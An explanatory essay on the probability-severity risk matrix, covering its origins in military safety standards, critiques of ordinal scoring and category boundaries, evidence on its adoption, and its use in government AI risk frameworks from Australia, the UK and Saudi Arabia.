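# The probability-severity risk matrix: its critics and its use in analysing AI risk

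## What a risk matrix is

A risk matrix is a grid for rating risks. The rows are usually categories of probability, such as "remote" or "frequent", and the columns are categories of severity, from minor injury or damage up to deaths. Each cell carries a rating and often a colour, from green for acceptable risks through yellow and orange to red for unacceptable ones. To rate a risk, someone picks a row and a column and reads off the cell where they meet. The British government's National Risk Register uses one such grid to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) cite the register in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* as an example of rating risks when precise numbers are hard to obtain.

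The grid is easy to draw and explain, but critics raise two different objections, which need different answers. The first is to the grid itself. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, traces this criticism to the risk analyst Anthony Cox and his colleagues, who argued that a matrix can do worse than random choice. Other critics object to the underlying assumption that probability and severity fully describe a risk.

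### The two-factor definition and the triplet

A risk matrix is based on a two-factor definition of risk. The usual source for the definition is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft safety standards. Guide 51 defines risk as the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the ...". Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The probability includes people's exposure to the hazard, the chance that something then goes wrong, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm once it does. An unguarded blade in a locked room is therefore a small risk, even though it could cause serious injury, because people are rarely exposed to it.

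The wording goes back at least to the guide's 1999 edition, which is cited as the source in IEC's *risk* (2013), an entry in an online vocabulary of engineering terms. The EU's AI Act now has almost the same sentence among its definitions, which are reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Touzet and colleagues apply the definition to AI, describing AI risk as a combination of the likelihood of events that AI causes or makes worse and the severity of what could follow. They prefer it to the definition in another international standard, ISO 31000, where risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. They argue that the ISO 31000 definition suits an organisation concerned with its own aims, but the risks of advanced AI reach well beyond the developer.

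Neither Guide 51 nor the AI Act fixes *how* the two factors combine. "Combination" need not mean multiplication. Two consultants had made a good deal of this point decades earlier. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, start from three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? One set of answers makes a triplet of scenario, probability and consequence, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

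R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does.

Suppose a warehouse has, in any given year, a 9% chance of a small fire costing £10,000 and a 1% chance of a large one costing £1 million. Each fire, with its probability and cost, is one triplet. Adding up the probabilities from the most damaging scenario down gives a 1% chance of losing £1 million or more and a 10% chance of losing £10,000 or more. With a longer list of scenarios, these points form a staircase when plotted, which Kaplan and Garrick smooth into what they call a risk curve. For them the curve *is* the risk, because "a single number is not a big enough concept" to convey it. They think one curve is not enough either, because the analyst is also unsure of the probabilities, so they use a family of curves. To critics who worry about the scenarios nobody thought of, they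 reply that the analyst can add a line to the list called "other" and give it a probability like the rest.

The triplet contains the same two factors as Guide 51, probability and severity, but it lists every scenario. A matrix usually assigns each risk to just one row and one column.

### Building a matrix: the American military grid

The contents list of the US Department of Defense's safety standard *MIL-STD-882A* (1977) puts hazard severity and hazard probability together under risk assessment, and the next edition, in 1984, included a grid of five rows and four columns. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) suggests that the matrix's rationale comes from Kaplan and Garrick, with their probabilities as rows and their consequences as columns. Their work fits the matrix logically, but it can't fully explain the matrix's origin, because the military had paired the two ratings four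 years before they published.

Critics keep returning to the grid in the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), or MIL-STD-882C. The Department replaced that edition with *Standard Practice for System Safety* in 2000, but Krisper still used one of the 1993 edition's grids in 2021, in an example where the larger of two fuel leaks gets the lower rating. The grid is a good model because the Department wrote out each step.

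The first step is to define the categories. A catastrophic mishap involves a death, the loss of the system or severe environmental damage. A critical one involves severe injury or major damage, a marginal one involves minor injury or minor damage, and a negligible one involves less than that. The five probability levels have descriptions in words (an occasional event is likely to occur some time in the life of an item) and example numerical ranges. The Department of Defense expects each programme to adapt these definitions, for instance by deciding what counts as "major" damage. It also asks for the size of the fleet, because a failure that is unlikely in any one aircraft can be expected across a thousand of them.

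The second step is to attach a decision to every cell. The Department's first example grid comes out like this:

| Probability (example range) | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A): above 1 in 10 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable with review |
| Probable (B): 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
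| Occasional (C): 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable |
| Remote (D): 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable |
| Improbable (E): below 1 in a million | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable |

The analyst then places each risk in a cell. Suppose a hydraulic hose on a vehicle could burst and injure the operator. Severity here means the *worst credible* mishap, so the analyst sets aside both the typical burst, which makes a mess, and the freak burst that destroys the vehicle. If the worst credible result is the loss of an eye, the injury is severe and the column is critical. The Department of Defense accepts that analysts generally can't put a number on probability early in a design. It allows a judgement in words based on research and the record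 of similar systems, provided the analyst writes down the reasons. If the engineers settle on 1 in 500 over the vehicle's life, the row is occasional and the cell is 2C.

The last step is to act on the rating. "Undesirable" means that the managing activity, usually the government office buying the system, has to decide whether to accept the risk. The contractor's first duty is to design the hazard out. If that isn't possible, the contractor turns to safety devices, then warnings, and then procedures and training. For the two worst severity categories, a written caution can't be the only measure without a special waiver. If the contractor reroutes the hose and the chance falls to 1 in 5,000, the hazard moves to cell 2D, which is still undesirable. If a shield then limits the worst credible injury to a shallow cut, the hazard moves to 3D, which is acceptable with review.

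How much of this is measurement and how much is choice? A second example grid in the same standard gives some idea. There the Department of Defense numbers the cells from 1 to 20 in order of priority, by its own account "somewhat arbitrarily", and sorts the numbers into the same four decisions. Three of the twenty cells come out differently. A frequent marginal mishap drops from unacceptable to undesirable. An occasional marginal one drops from undesirable to acceptable with review, and so does a remote critical one, which is where the hose stood after the rerouting. The Department presents both grids as examples that won't fit every programme, so this isn't a blunder. But the line between "undesirable" and "acceptable" is somebody's policy, and no amount of care in estimating the hose's failure rate will settle where it goes. (For a first look at software, whose failures have no useful track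 record, the Department replaces the probability rows altogether with categories for how much control the software has over the hardware.)

Other organisations vary the design. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's guidance page *Safety Risk Matrices*, each axis typically has three to eight bands, which can be words, rough descriptions such as "once per year on one site", or numerical ranges. Most matrices put the worst risks at the top right, whereas the American grid puts them at the top left.

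### Ordinal scales, expected loss and equal-risk curves

The categories on each axis form an ordinal scale, and much of the later argument depends on what such a scale permits. Krisper uses a classification of scales by the psychologist S. S. Stevens. A nominal scale only separates things into kinds, like apples and pears. An ordinal scale puts them in order, like finishing places in a race, but doesn't show how far apart they are. First and second place may be separated by a hundredth of a second or by an hour. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences are also meaningful, and on a ratio scale, such as weight or probability, so are ratios.

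Suppose the four columns of a matrix stand for accidents that kill 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 people, and someone numbers them 1 to 4. An accident in column 4 kills a thousand times as many people as one in column 1, not four times as many. The numbers form an ordinal scale, which shows only the order of the columns, so numbering them 1, 5, 6 and 40 would be just as correct.

Deaths and probabilities themselves are on ratio scales, so they can be multiplied. Multiplying the probability of an unwanted event by some measure of its severity gives the expected loss, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as one of the established meanings of "risk". A 1 in 100 chance of an accident that kills 10 people has an expected loss of 0.1 deaths. Where several outcomes are possible, the expected loss is the sum over all of them. For the warehouse, that is (0.09 × £10,000) + (0.01 × £1,000,000)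 = £900 + £10,000 = £10,900 a year. The rarer fire accounts for more than nine tenths of this total.

Kaplan and Garrick think expected loss is a misleading definition of risk. They write that risk is probability *and* consequence, not probability *times* consequence, because multiplying the two equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. For example, a firm with £500,000 in the bank could keep paying for a small fire every few years, but one large fire would bankrupt it. Defining risk by both factors doesn't require ranking risks by expected loss, though people often go from one to the other.

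An equal-risk curve joins all the points with the same expected loss, which is probability multiplied by severity, on a graph with numerical probability on one axis and numerical severity on the other. A 1 in 10 chance of one death, a 1 in 100 chance of ten deaths and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hundred deaths all have an expected loss of 0.1 deaths, so they lie on the same curve. On ordinary axes the curve is a hyperbola, p × s = k, where k is the expected loss. On logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the value by ten, it becomes a straight diagonal line, since log p + log s = log k.

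The diagonals matter because the cells of a matrix are rectangles. The UK Ministry of Defence points out that when each band covers a factor of ten, the risk inside a single cell varies by a factor of 100. For example, a cell might cover accidents that have a yearly probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 and kill between one and ten people. The expected loss is 0.00001 deaths a year at the cell's mildest corner and 0.001 at its worst. The Ministry concludes that the matrix can show large differences in risk but not small ones.

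### The definition, the plot and the grid

A graph like that one, with each risk as a dot at its numerical probability and severity, is a continuous plot and has no categories or colours. Goerlandt and Reniers (2016), in *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams*, group plots and matrices together as probability-consequence diagrams, but they study only the continuous kind, following earlier researchers who found it more accurate. They also treat a diagram as a way to display a risk analysis, not as the analysis itself.

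An objection to the grid, then, need not apply to the plot or the definition. If two risks a hundredfold apart share a cell, the cells are at fault, and the problem disappears on a continuous plot. The objection that nobody knows the probability of an unprecedented disaster applies to both the grid and the plot. It arguably applies more to the plot, because placing a dot requires a number, while choosing a cell requires only a range. The definition may still be sound, since a quantity can be the right one to ask about and still be very hard to estimate. Wall, however, argues that risk also depends on how the decision maker feels about the possible outcomes. Redrawing the grid cannot answer this objection, because it concerns the definition.

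An argument for using probability and severity also doesn't justify every feature of a matrix built on them. Even proof that they are the right two quantities would not justify where a committee drew the line between yellow and red.

### What people use a matrix for

It also matters what the grid is used for. The least demanding use is screening, a first sorting to decide which risks need closer analysis. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends the matrix for this early in a project, when there are many hazards and little information about them. A screening tool can misjudge many risks and still be useful, as long as it doesn't exclude a serious one from further analysis. Overrating a minor risk only wastes a few hours of an analyst's time.

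To rank risks, a matrix must also put them in the right order. Wall mentions people using matrices to rank research projects, military options and possible terrorist threats. The UK Ministry of Defence considers matrices good for comparing issues within one system, but warns that using the same matrix for different systems doesn't make the results comparable, since the systems may differ in how many people they expose to risk and how often they run.

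Allocating money is even harder. The Department of Defense wants decision makers to compare the amount of risk with the time and money needed to reduce it. A matrix has no axis for cost, and one rating can't be subtracted from another. The hose went from 2C to 3D, but we can't tell from those two codes whether the rerouting and the shield were worth the money.

Matrices are also used to decide which risks are tolerable. Guide 51 defines a tolerable risk as one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society, so this decision requires judging the absolute level of risk. The UK Ministry of Defence considers matrices poor at this. It advises against using one to check whether a system meets a numerical safety target, or as the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues, which would include most of the AI risks people worry about. It adds that a matrix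 assesses issues one at a time, so a project's total risk can be unacceptable even when each issue is rated acceptable.

People also use the matrix to communicate. Non-specialists understand it quickly, which the UK Ministry of Defence counts among its main advantages. The rating can also determine who has to sign off on a risk. In the third American example grid, a high risk goes to the Service Acquisition Executive, a medium risk goes to the Program Executive Officer, and a low risk stays with the program manager.

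## How widely risk matrices are used, and what their use proves

Most of the evidence that organisations use risk matrices consists of documents that recommend them. These documents don't show how many people follow the recommendation or whether it improves their decisions. This weakens the argument that the matrix has presumably been useful because so many organisations, including armies, hospitals and oil companies, have kept it for decades.

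### Standards and national registers

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, wrote that the American military standard MIL-STD-882C and a 1999 standard for Australia and New Zealand had "stimulated adoption" of risk matrices among organisations and consultants. By 2008 matrices were popular in terrorism analysis, highway construction, office buildings, climate change and enterprise risk management, the attempt to manage all of an organisation's risks together.

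ISO 31000 covers risk management in any kind of organisation, and its companion IEC 31010 describes particular techniques, including the matrix. The UK Ministry of Defence reprints an example grid from IEC 31010 next to others from British defence, the International Maritime Organization and the offshore oil and gas industry. A guest article for Wolters Kluwer (2018) uses an example matrix from the UK Civil Aviation Authority. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) reports that the World Health Organization has adopted matrices for sudden health emergencies and for drinking water. Australia and the Canadian province of Alberta also use them for drinking water.

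The international standard that includes risk matrices gives them only a lukewarm endorsement. In the passage quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, it says that matrices are fairly easy to use and rank risks quickly, but it also lists five limitations. These include that the scales are hard to define unambiguously, that low risks can't be added up into a medium one, and that different raters tend to give quite different answers. That last limitation conflicts with a requirement of the UK's National Health Service, that a matrix give consistent results whichever member of staff fills it in. The NHS also wants its matrix to be simple, to cover many kinds of risk and to be easy for local hospitals to adapt, but its list doesn't include a requirement that bigger risks rank above smaller ones.

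*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) uses the grid in Britain's National Risk Register as its model. The grid has five categories of likelihood, from below 0.2% to above 25%, and five of impact. The register rates the reasonable worst case of each threat, a severe but plausible version that represents all the others. Officials use the register to guide decisions, and the government publishes a version for the public.

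Sutherland and colleagues also mention some less visible users, who fill in a matrix only because a regulation or compliance guideline requires it. Assessing risk is a small and occasional part of their job. Any count of users should include them, even though they didn't choose the matrix.

### Counting papers in the oil industry

The nearest thing to a count comes from petroleum engineering. Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel searched OnePetro, a database of the industry's papers, for "risk matrix" and "risk matrices" and found 527 papers. They removed 120 from before 2000, which left 407, and then kept only the 68 that both promoted the matrix as a best practice and demonstrated one. Removing papers that presented the same example left 30. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, published in the petroleum engineering trade journal JPT,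 summarises their work.

These numbers don't measure how often risk matrices are used. The 527 papers all contain a phrase, but any of them may praise the matrix, criticise it or mention it only in passing. Nobody knows how many of the other papers in the database describe projects that used a matrix, so a rate of use can't be calculated. Engineers can also use a matrix without writing a paper to recommend it, so although the 68 are about a sixth of the 407, the share of the industry that approves of matrices may be larger.

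The 30 papers are even less useful as a measure of the matrix's popularity, because the researchers picked them for promoting it. Thomas complains in a thesis on the subject that the papers don't discuss alternatives to matrices or their pros and cons. That's true and worth knowing, but papers selected for recommending matrices are the least likely to include doubts about them.

The 30 papers can show how people build matrices when they think they are doing it well. Twenty-five give higher scores to worse risks, and the other five give them lower scores. Most of the 30 also colour their cells inconsistently. According to JPT, the usual size is five by five, though some companies use three by three and others eight by eight. Most matrices are square, though there is no technical reason for this.

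If repetition accounts for the whole drop from 68 papers to 30, more than half of the papers that demonstrated a matrix were duplicates of some kind. Some of these could be one team writing up the same project twice. But the repetition also fits with the observation in JPT that many practitioners take their category ranges from their company's best-practice document, so at least part of the matrix's spread is due to copying.

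Companies also use risk matrices partly because industry standards recommend them. The American Petroleum Institute recommends matrices for deciding which equipment to inspect first. NORSOK, the Norwegian petroleum industry's set of standards, recommends them for most of its illustrations of risk analysis. The industry wrote those standards to replace oil companies' own specifications as far as possible and to serve as references in the authorities' regulations. A company drilling off Norway therefore has good reasons to keep using a matrix that are unrelated to how well it ranks risks.

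### AI: the definition without the grid, and the grid without the definition

Many official documents on AI define risk by probability and severity without using a grid, so it's easy to overcount adoption of the matrix. The EU's AI Act is one example, since a risk curve of Kaplan and Garrick's kind would satisfy its definition as well as a grid would. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for organisations that build or use AI, defines risk by an event's probability and the size of its consequences, good or bad, but doesn't prescribe a matrix. ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on managing AI risk, builds on ISO 31000, so it starts from that standard's definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives.

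Governments still use the matrix in their instructions to the people who buy and run AI systems. This is evidence that it has been adopted for AI, whereas these three documents are not.

The Australian Government's *Risk assessment for use of AI* gives agencies a grid with five levels of likelihood, from rare to almost certain, and five of consequence, from insignificant to severe. It suggests ten risks to rate, such as unfair discrimination, loss of privacy, harm to people or the environment, and damage to public confidence. Six of the 25 cells are low, eleven are medium and eight are high. A rare but severe harm and an almost certain but insignificant one are both medium.

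The same grid appears in the Australian Government's *Threshold assessment*, part of a pilot scheme for checking agencies' AI projects. The form limits the reasons given for each risk to 200 words. The government's *Risk consequence guidance table* helps agencies choose the column, which shows how severe the consequence would be. For example, if an AI system makes a service harder to reach, a brief technical problem that staff quickly resolve counts as insignificant, while limited and reversible difficulties for some people count as minor.

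The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) has teams score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Its definition of a risk, "a potential future event that affects your objectives", mentions neither factor and is closer to ISO 31000's. The EU defines risk by the two factors but doesn't provide a grid. The UK government admits that AI projects lack the historical data needed to estimate likelihood, and tells teams to combine whatever records they have with tests of the model, expert judgement and trials with users.

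Saudi Arabia's national AI risk framework defines risk by three elements, but its risk matrix scores only two of them. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) published the framework in April 2026, and *What Saudi Arabia's AI risk management framework means for organisations*, a guide by the law firm Gowling WLG, describes it. The three elements are how likely a system is to cause harm, how bad the harm could be, and the uncertainty about how the model will behave with real data in real surroundings. Gowling WLG thinks the third element is what separates AI risk from ordinary operational risk. The matrix has four levels each for likelihood and severity, and the risk level is the product of the two scores. A rater who is unsure about a model can raise its likelihood score, but the final rating won't show that this happened.

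SDAIA's worked example is a government agency whose staff use a language model to draft memos and internal reports. A person checks every draft, and the system handles nothing secret. The example lists eight risks, all rated medium. Gowling WLG presents this as a sign of a careful process, and in one respect that's fair, since each safeguard has an owner, a deadline and a measure of success. But seven of the grid's sixteen cells are medium, and the agency can't use eight identical ratings to decide which risk to deal with first. The benefit comes from making the list, which the agency could have done without the grid.

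These governments have also adopted rather different matrices under the same name, so two officials who both say they "use a risk matrix" may agree on very little beyond the table's layout. A harm with a 3% probability is "rare" in the British toolkit, where that band covers everything below 5%, and "unlikely" in SDAIA's framework, the second of four levels. It falls in the middle band of five on the scale of Britain's National Risk Register, and would be "probable" on the American military grid. Some of the gap is legitimate, because SDAIA measures probability per year and the American military measures it over an item's life.

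These grids are for agencies and businesses that use AI. The companies that develop the most advanced models mostly build their safety frameworks around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards.

### An organisation that dropped likelihood

Organisations can also stop using risk matrices. Sutherland and colleagues list the World Economic Forum, which surveys experts and leaders each year for its *Global Risks Report*, among the users of matrices. According to Wikipedia's entry on the report, the 2020 edition listed the top five risks by likelihood and the top five by impact, and pandemics were on neither list.

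Two years later, the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2022* no longer ranked risks by likelihood. One part of its survey ranks them by potential damage and another covers knock-on effects, and none of the graphics the Forum lists as made from the answers is about likelihood. The main ranking in the *Global Risks Report 2026* is also by severity, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" is fifth on the ten-year list but outside the top ten on the two-year list.

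This change isn't clear evidence that the critics of matrices prevailed, because a wish for a shorter questionnaire or a single headline ranking would explain it just as well. Likelihood may also still influence the survey's results. Someone who ranks AI fifth over ten years but leaves it out of the two-year ranking is probably thinking, at least in part, about how likely the bad outcomes are to arrive within each period. The time horizon may therefore capture some of what the likelihood axis measured, without anyone having to state a probability.

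### The argument from adoption

Julian Talbot, who defends matrices against their academic critics, points out that many highly successful organisations, perhaps most, use them. But he concedes that he could find no evidence connecting the use of matrices with an organisation's long-term survival. Without such evidence, the users' success does little to show that matrices help, because successful organisations also have things in common that don't explain their success.

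Wide use is evidence of usefulness only if something weeds out the matrices that fail. Carpenters weed out bad hammers because they can see when one breaks and are free to buy a different kind. Users of matrices often aren't free to switch, as the Norwegian standards and the compliance guidelines show. A company that thinks its matrix is useless may still need one to satisfy an inspector.

The bigger problem is that a matrix's errors about rare events are hard to notice. Suppose a chemical plant's matrix puts the chance of an explosion at 1 in 10,000 a year, and the true chance is 1 in 1,000. The plant has a 98% chance of going twenty years without an explosion, compared with 99.8% if the matrix had been right. Either way, the managers will most likely see no explosion and believe that their matrix worked. Errors about common mishaps are easier to spot. If a warehouse rates back injuries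 as rare and three people hurt their backs within a few months, everyone can see the mistake. Long experience could therefore support using matrices for simple risks such as lifting heavy loads, where Talbot suggests they can be cost-effective. It can't do much to support using them for the rare disasters that worry people most about AI.

There's some evidence that criticism doesn't stop people from using matrices either. Vatanpour and colleagues looked for Cox's criticism in the public health literature and found little sign that it had affected practice, even though more health bodies were adopting matrices. Given this silence, it's more likely that most public health officials never came across the criticism than that they studied it and found an answer.

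Even when people are free to choose, they may value a matrix for reasons other than accuracy. Jordan, Mitterhofer and Jørgensen (2018), in *The interdiscursive appeal of risk matrices*, argue that its appeal is largely symbolic, because placing a complicated and perhaps poorly understood process on a coloured grid makes it look simple and manageable. *The performativity of risk management frameworks and technologies* (2018), a study of risk management in a large project, describes a more harmful case, in which the tools shield a failing framework from criticism and people feel safer than they should.

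Risk matrices are also used because they are familiar. *Managing psychosocial hazards in the workplace*, which uses data from 7,242 people at a German steel manufacturer, presents its statistics on work and health in a matrix partly because risk managers already know the format. That is a sensible reason, but it also means that each new matrix makes the next one more likely, regardless of how good the resulting decisions are.

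The British, Australian and Saudi governments all started from existing risk guidance or frameworks, so treating their AI matrices as three independent endorsements of the method would be double counting. The British toolkit follows the Orange Book, the government's general guidance on risk. The Australian Government refers agencies to its existing risk policy, and Saudi Arabia's SDAIA reviewed the leading international frameworks before writing its own. The British and Saudi documents also date from 2026, so there has hardly been time for either to succeed or fail.

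Matrices may still be worth having as a cheap, familiar tool that gets engineers and managers to discuss risks together. Talbot is right that researchers have paid little attention to benefits of this kind. But an organisation could get these benefits for years from a matrix that doesn't rank its risks correctly.

### Has anyone tested them?

If direct tests showed whether risk matrices improve decisions, there would be no need to argue from how widely they are used. When Cox wrote in 2008, little research had rigorously tested this. About five years later, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel could find no published scientific study showing that matrices improve decisions.

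Researchers have since run several tests, but most didn't examine whether matrices improve decisions. Vatanpour and colleagues used Canadian data to place twelve infections that can spread through blood transfusions on a matrix, then compared the ratings with probability multiplied by severity. The matrix did reasonably well for the real infections, since those it rated medium were bigger risks than those it rated low. The order went wrong only after the researchers added four invented data points that fitted the trend in the real ones. They advise keeping the matrix and using it to inform decisions, not to drive them. No one in the study had to make a decision, but it's a fair test of whether a matrix agrees with a formula, although the severity numbers in the formula were themselves matters of judgement.

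Sutherland and colleagues instead tested ordinary people, in two online experiments with 2,699 participants. Some saw a matrix and others read a short paragraph with the same information, and then they answered questions about it. The matrix didn't always work better than the paragraph. A redesigned matrix, with cells that grow as the risk grows, did better. Even so, people who used it got 11 of the 18 harder questions right, according to the Winton Centre's *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet from the same Cambridge group. These are good experiments, but people need more than an understanding of the matrix to make better decisions.

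A survey of healthcare staff, *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices* (2025), found that a traditional matrix and a graphical one led to systematically different ratings of identical scenarios. At most one of the two sets of ratings can be right, and the comparison alone isn't enough to tell which.

Less rigorous sources offer opinions on both sides. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, draws on more than 11,000 hazard reviews and concludes that a matrix distracts expert teams from brainstorming and doesn't improve their judgement. The firm doesn't explain how it measured good judgement, so the number of reviews is weaker evidence than it seems. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), an American guide for leaders of public agencies, calls matrices "simple but valuable tools" but cites no test to support this.

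Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel put the burden of proof on those who recommend the matrix. That seems right for decisions about blowouts and explosions, though anyone who recommends a replacement should carry the same burden. An experiment to test the matrix wouldn't be hard to design. Two groups of managers would get the same hazards, estimates and budget. One group would sort the hazards on a matrix and the other would work from a plain list, and researchers would compare how much expected harm each group's spending would prevent.

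## Multiplying scores and drawing category boundaries

The British government's AI toolkit and Saudi Arabia's AI framework both tell raters to multiply their scores for likelihood and severity, as do many other matrices. The scores are only names for categories, although multiplying them makes the result look like a calculation of risk. Krisper shows the problem by replacing the numbers with the words they stand for, since nobody would try to multiply "high" by "moderate". Writing 3 for "high" and 2 for "moderate" makes an answer of 6 seem reasonable, but the 6 has no identifiable unit.

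The international standard IEC 31010 accepts this objection. Its 2019 edition, which Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021) reproduces in full, states that "Mathematical formulae cannot be applied to ordinal scales".

### Relabelling the categories

A ranking that depends on which ordinal labels someone chose tells us about the labels and not about the risks.

Suppose a hospital uses a five-by-five matrix with both scales labelled 1 to 5. A computer outage that delays appointments has probability 2 and severity 3, so it scores 2 × 3 = 6. A fire on a ward has probability 1 and severity 5, so it scores 1 × 5 = 5 and ranks below the outage. If the hospital relabels both scales 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, one of the sets Krisper lists, the outage scores 2 × 4 = 8 and the fire scores 1 × 16 = 16. The fire now ranks first, although the hospital still considers each event as likely and as severe as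 before. Adding the original labels instead of multiplying them also puts the fire first, by 6 to 5.

A risk that is both more probable and more severe than another will score higher however the axes are relabelled. The 25 cells of the hospital's matrix make 300 pairs, and in 200 of them one cell is at least as high on both axes. In the other 100, one risk is more probable and the other more severe, and someone who can choose the labels for each axis separately can make either one score higher. People most need help with these 100 pairs, because they can see without a matrix that a more probable and more severe accident is the bigger risk.

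Multiplying two labels from 1 to 5 also gives only 14 different scores: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, 15, 16, 20 and 25. A score of 5 can mean a rare catastrophe or an almost certain nuisance. Organisations then sort the scores into levels, and Krisper complains that they often choose the thresholds for simplicity. If 1 to 5 counts as low and 6 to 10 as medium, as in one of Krisper's examples, the hospital's fire is a low risk and its outage a medium one. Krisper also warns against starting a scale at 0, because a zero on one scale makes the product zero, however high the other score is.

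### Three outcomes of a drilling problem

In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found the same problem in an example from the oil industry. A well is losing fluid during drilling, and engineers have to rank three possible outcomes on a six-by-six matrix. The table gives each outcome's score with the categories numbered upwards (6 is worst) and downwards (1 is worst), along with its expected loss based on the paper's midpoint costs.

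| Outcome | Probability | Cost | Score, numbered upwards | Score, numbered downwards | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | $3 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (first) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) | $1.2 million (third) |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $12.5 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (third) | $1.25 million (second) |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (third) | 5 × 1 = 5 (first) | $2.5 million (first) |

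The blowout ranks last when the scale is numbered upwards and first when it is numbered downwards. Neither ranking matches the order of expected losses, which upward numbering reverses. The $50 million is an assumption, since the top cost category has no upper limit, but the blowout has the largest expected loss at any cost above $25 million. Thomas and colleagues imagine an engineer defending the resulting safety plan in court while a lawyer points out that numbering the scale the other way would have produced a different plan.

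The reversal comes from multiplying the scores, so they go too far in considering it inherent in risk matrices. The engineers who first published the example treated all the cells on a diagonal as equally risky, which amounts to adding the scores. The three sums are 9, 8 and 8 when the scales are numbered upwards, and 5, 6 and 6 when they are numbered downwards, where lower means riskier, so severe fluid losses come first both times. Reversing the numbering never changes a ranking by sums, because on a six-point scale it turns each label *a* into 7 − *a* and each sum *a* + *b* into 14 − (*a* + *b*). However, adding still ranks the blowout too low, tied for last.

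### Moving the boundaries

Someone also has to decide where each category begins and ends. To test how much this matters, Thomas and colleagues fixed the lowest category, which for probability was up to 1%. They set the upper limit of each higher category at *n* times its lower limit, except for the top category, which ran to the end of the scale. With *n* = 2, the probability boundaries fall at 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, and with *n* = 3, they fall at 1%, 3%, 9%, 27% and 81%. The researchers then varied *n* on one axis at a time and multiplied the scores as before.

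With upward numbering and *n* = 2.15 on the probability axis, loss of well control ranks first. At 2.20 it ranks last, and at 2.25 it ranks second. Raising *n* from 2.15 to 2.20 moves the boundary between categories 4 and 5 from 9.9% to 10.6%. Loss of well control, estimated at 10%, therefore drops from category 5 to category 4 and loses a fifth of its score. At 2.25 another boundary has passed the blowout's 5% estimate, so the blowout drops a category too. Adding the scores instead of multiplying them wouldn't prevent such changes. The sums give a three-way tie at 2.15 and put loss of well control last at 2.20.

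The ranking stayed the same throughout in only one of the four arrangements they tried. In that arrangement, they numbered upwards and varied the cost categories, and the blowout always ranked last.

Three outcomes from one well are only an illustration, and any system of categories is sensitive near its boundaries. But a teacher can give a reason for a pass mark, whereas nobody has a reason to prefer 2.15 to 2.20. JPT notes that no well-established rules exist for choosing the categories. The expected losses in the table don't depend on where the boundaries are.

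Thomas and colleagues also object that categories differ greatly in width. In one of the matrices they reviewed, the lowest probability category covers 0.001% of the range and the fourth covers 99%. This criticism is weaker, because any scale that goes up in factors of ten has categories of very unequal width, and such a scale is sensible for risks that range from one in a million to one in ten.

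### The lie factor

Scores also shrink the differences between risks. In the drilling example a blowout costs four times as much as a loss of well control, but its severity score is only 1.2 times as high, 6 against 5. To measure the shrinkage, Thomas and colleagues borrow the "lie factor" from Edward Tufte, a writer on the graphical display of data, who holds that the size of a number as drawn should be proportional to the number itself. For a lower category 1 and a higher category 2, they define it as

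LF = ΔV / ΔS, where ΔV = |V₂ − V₁| / V₁ and ΔS = |S₂ − S₁| / S₁

V is the midpoint value of a category and S is its score. A lie factor of 1 means that the scores grow at the same rate as the data, and a higher factor means that they understate the growth. From the third cost category to the fourth, the midpoint rises from $625,000 to $3 million, an increase of 380%, while the score rises from 3 to 4, an increase of 33%. The lie factor is 3.8 divided by a third, or 11.4.

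Thomas and colleagues give average lie factors for nine of the 30 oil industry papers they reviewed. On the severity axis the averages run from 1 to 745, and on the probability axis, where they could calculate it, from 3 to 5,935. All nine matrices have a factor above 1 on at least one axis. These figures are on the low side, because the top severity category in every matrix is open-ended and would have made the factor infinite, so the researchers used the second-highest category as the upper limit. (They also write that none of the 30 papers had enough numbers for the calculation, which contradicts their own results.)

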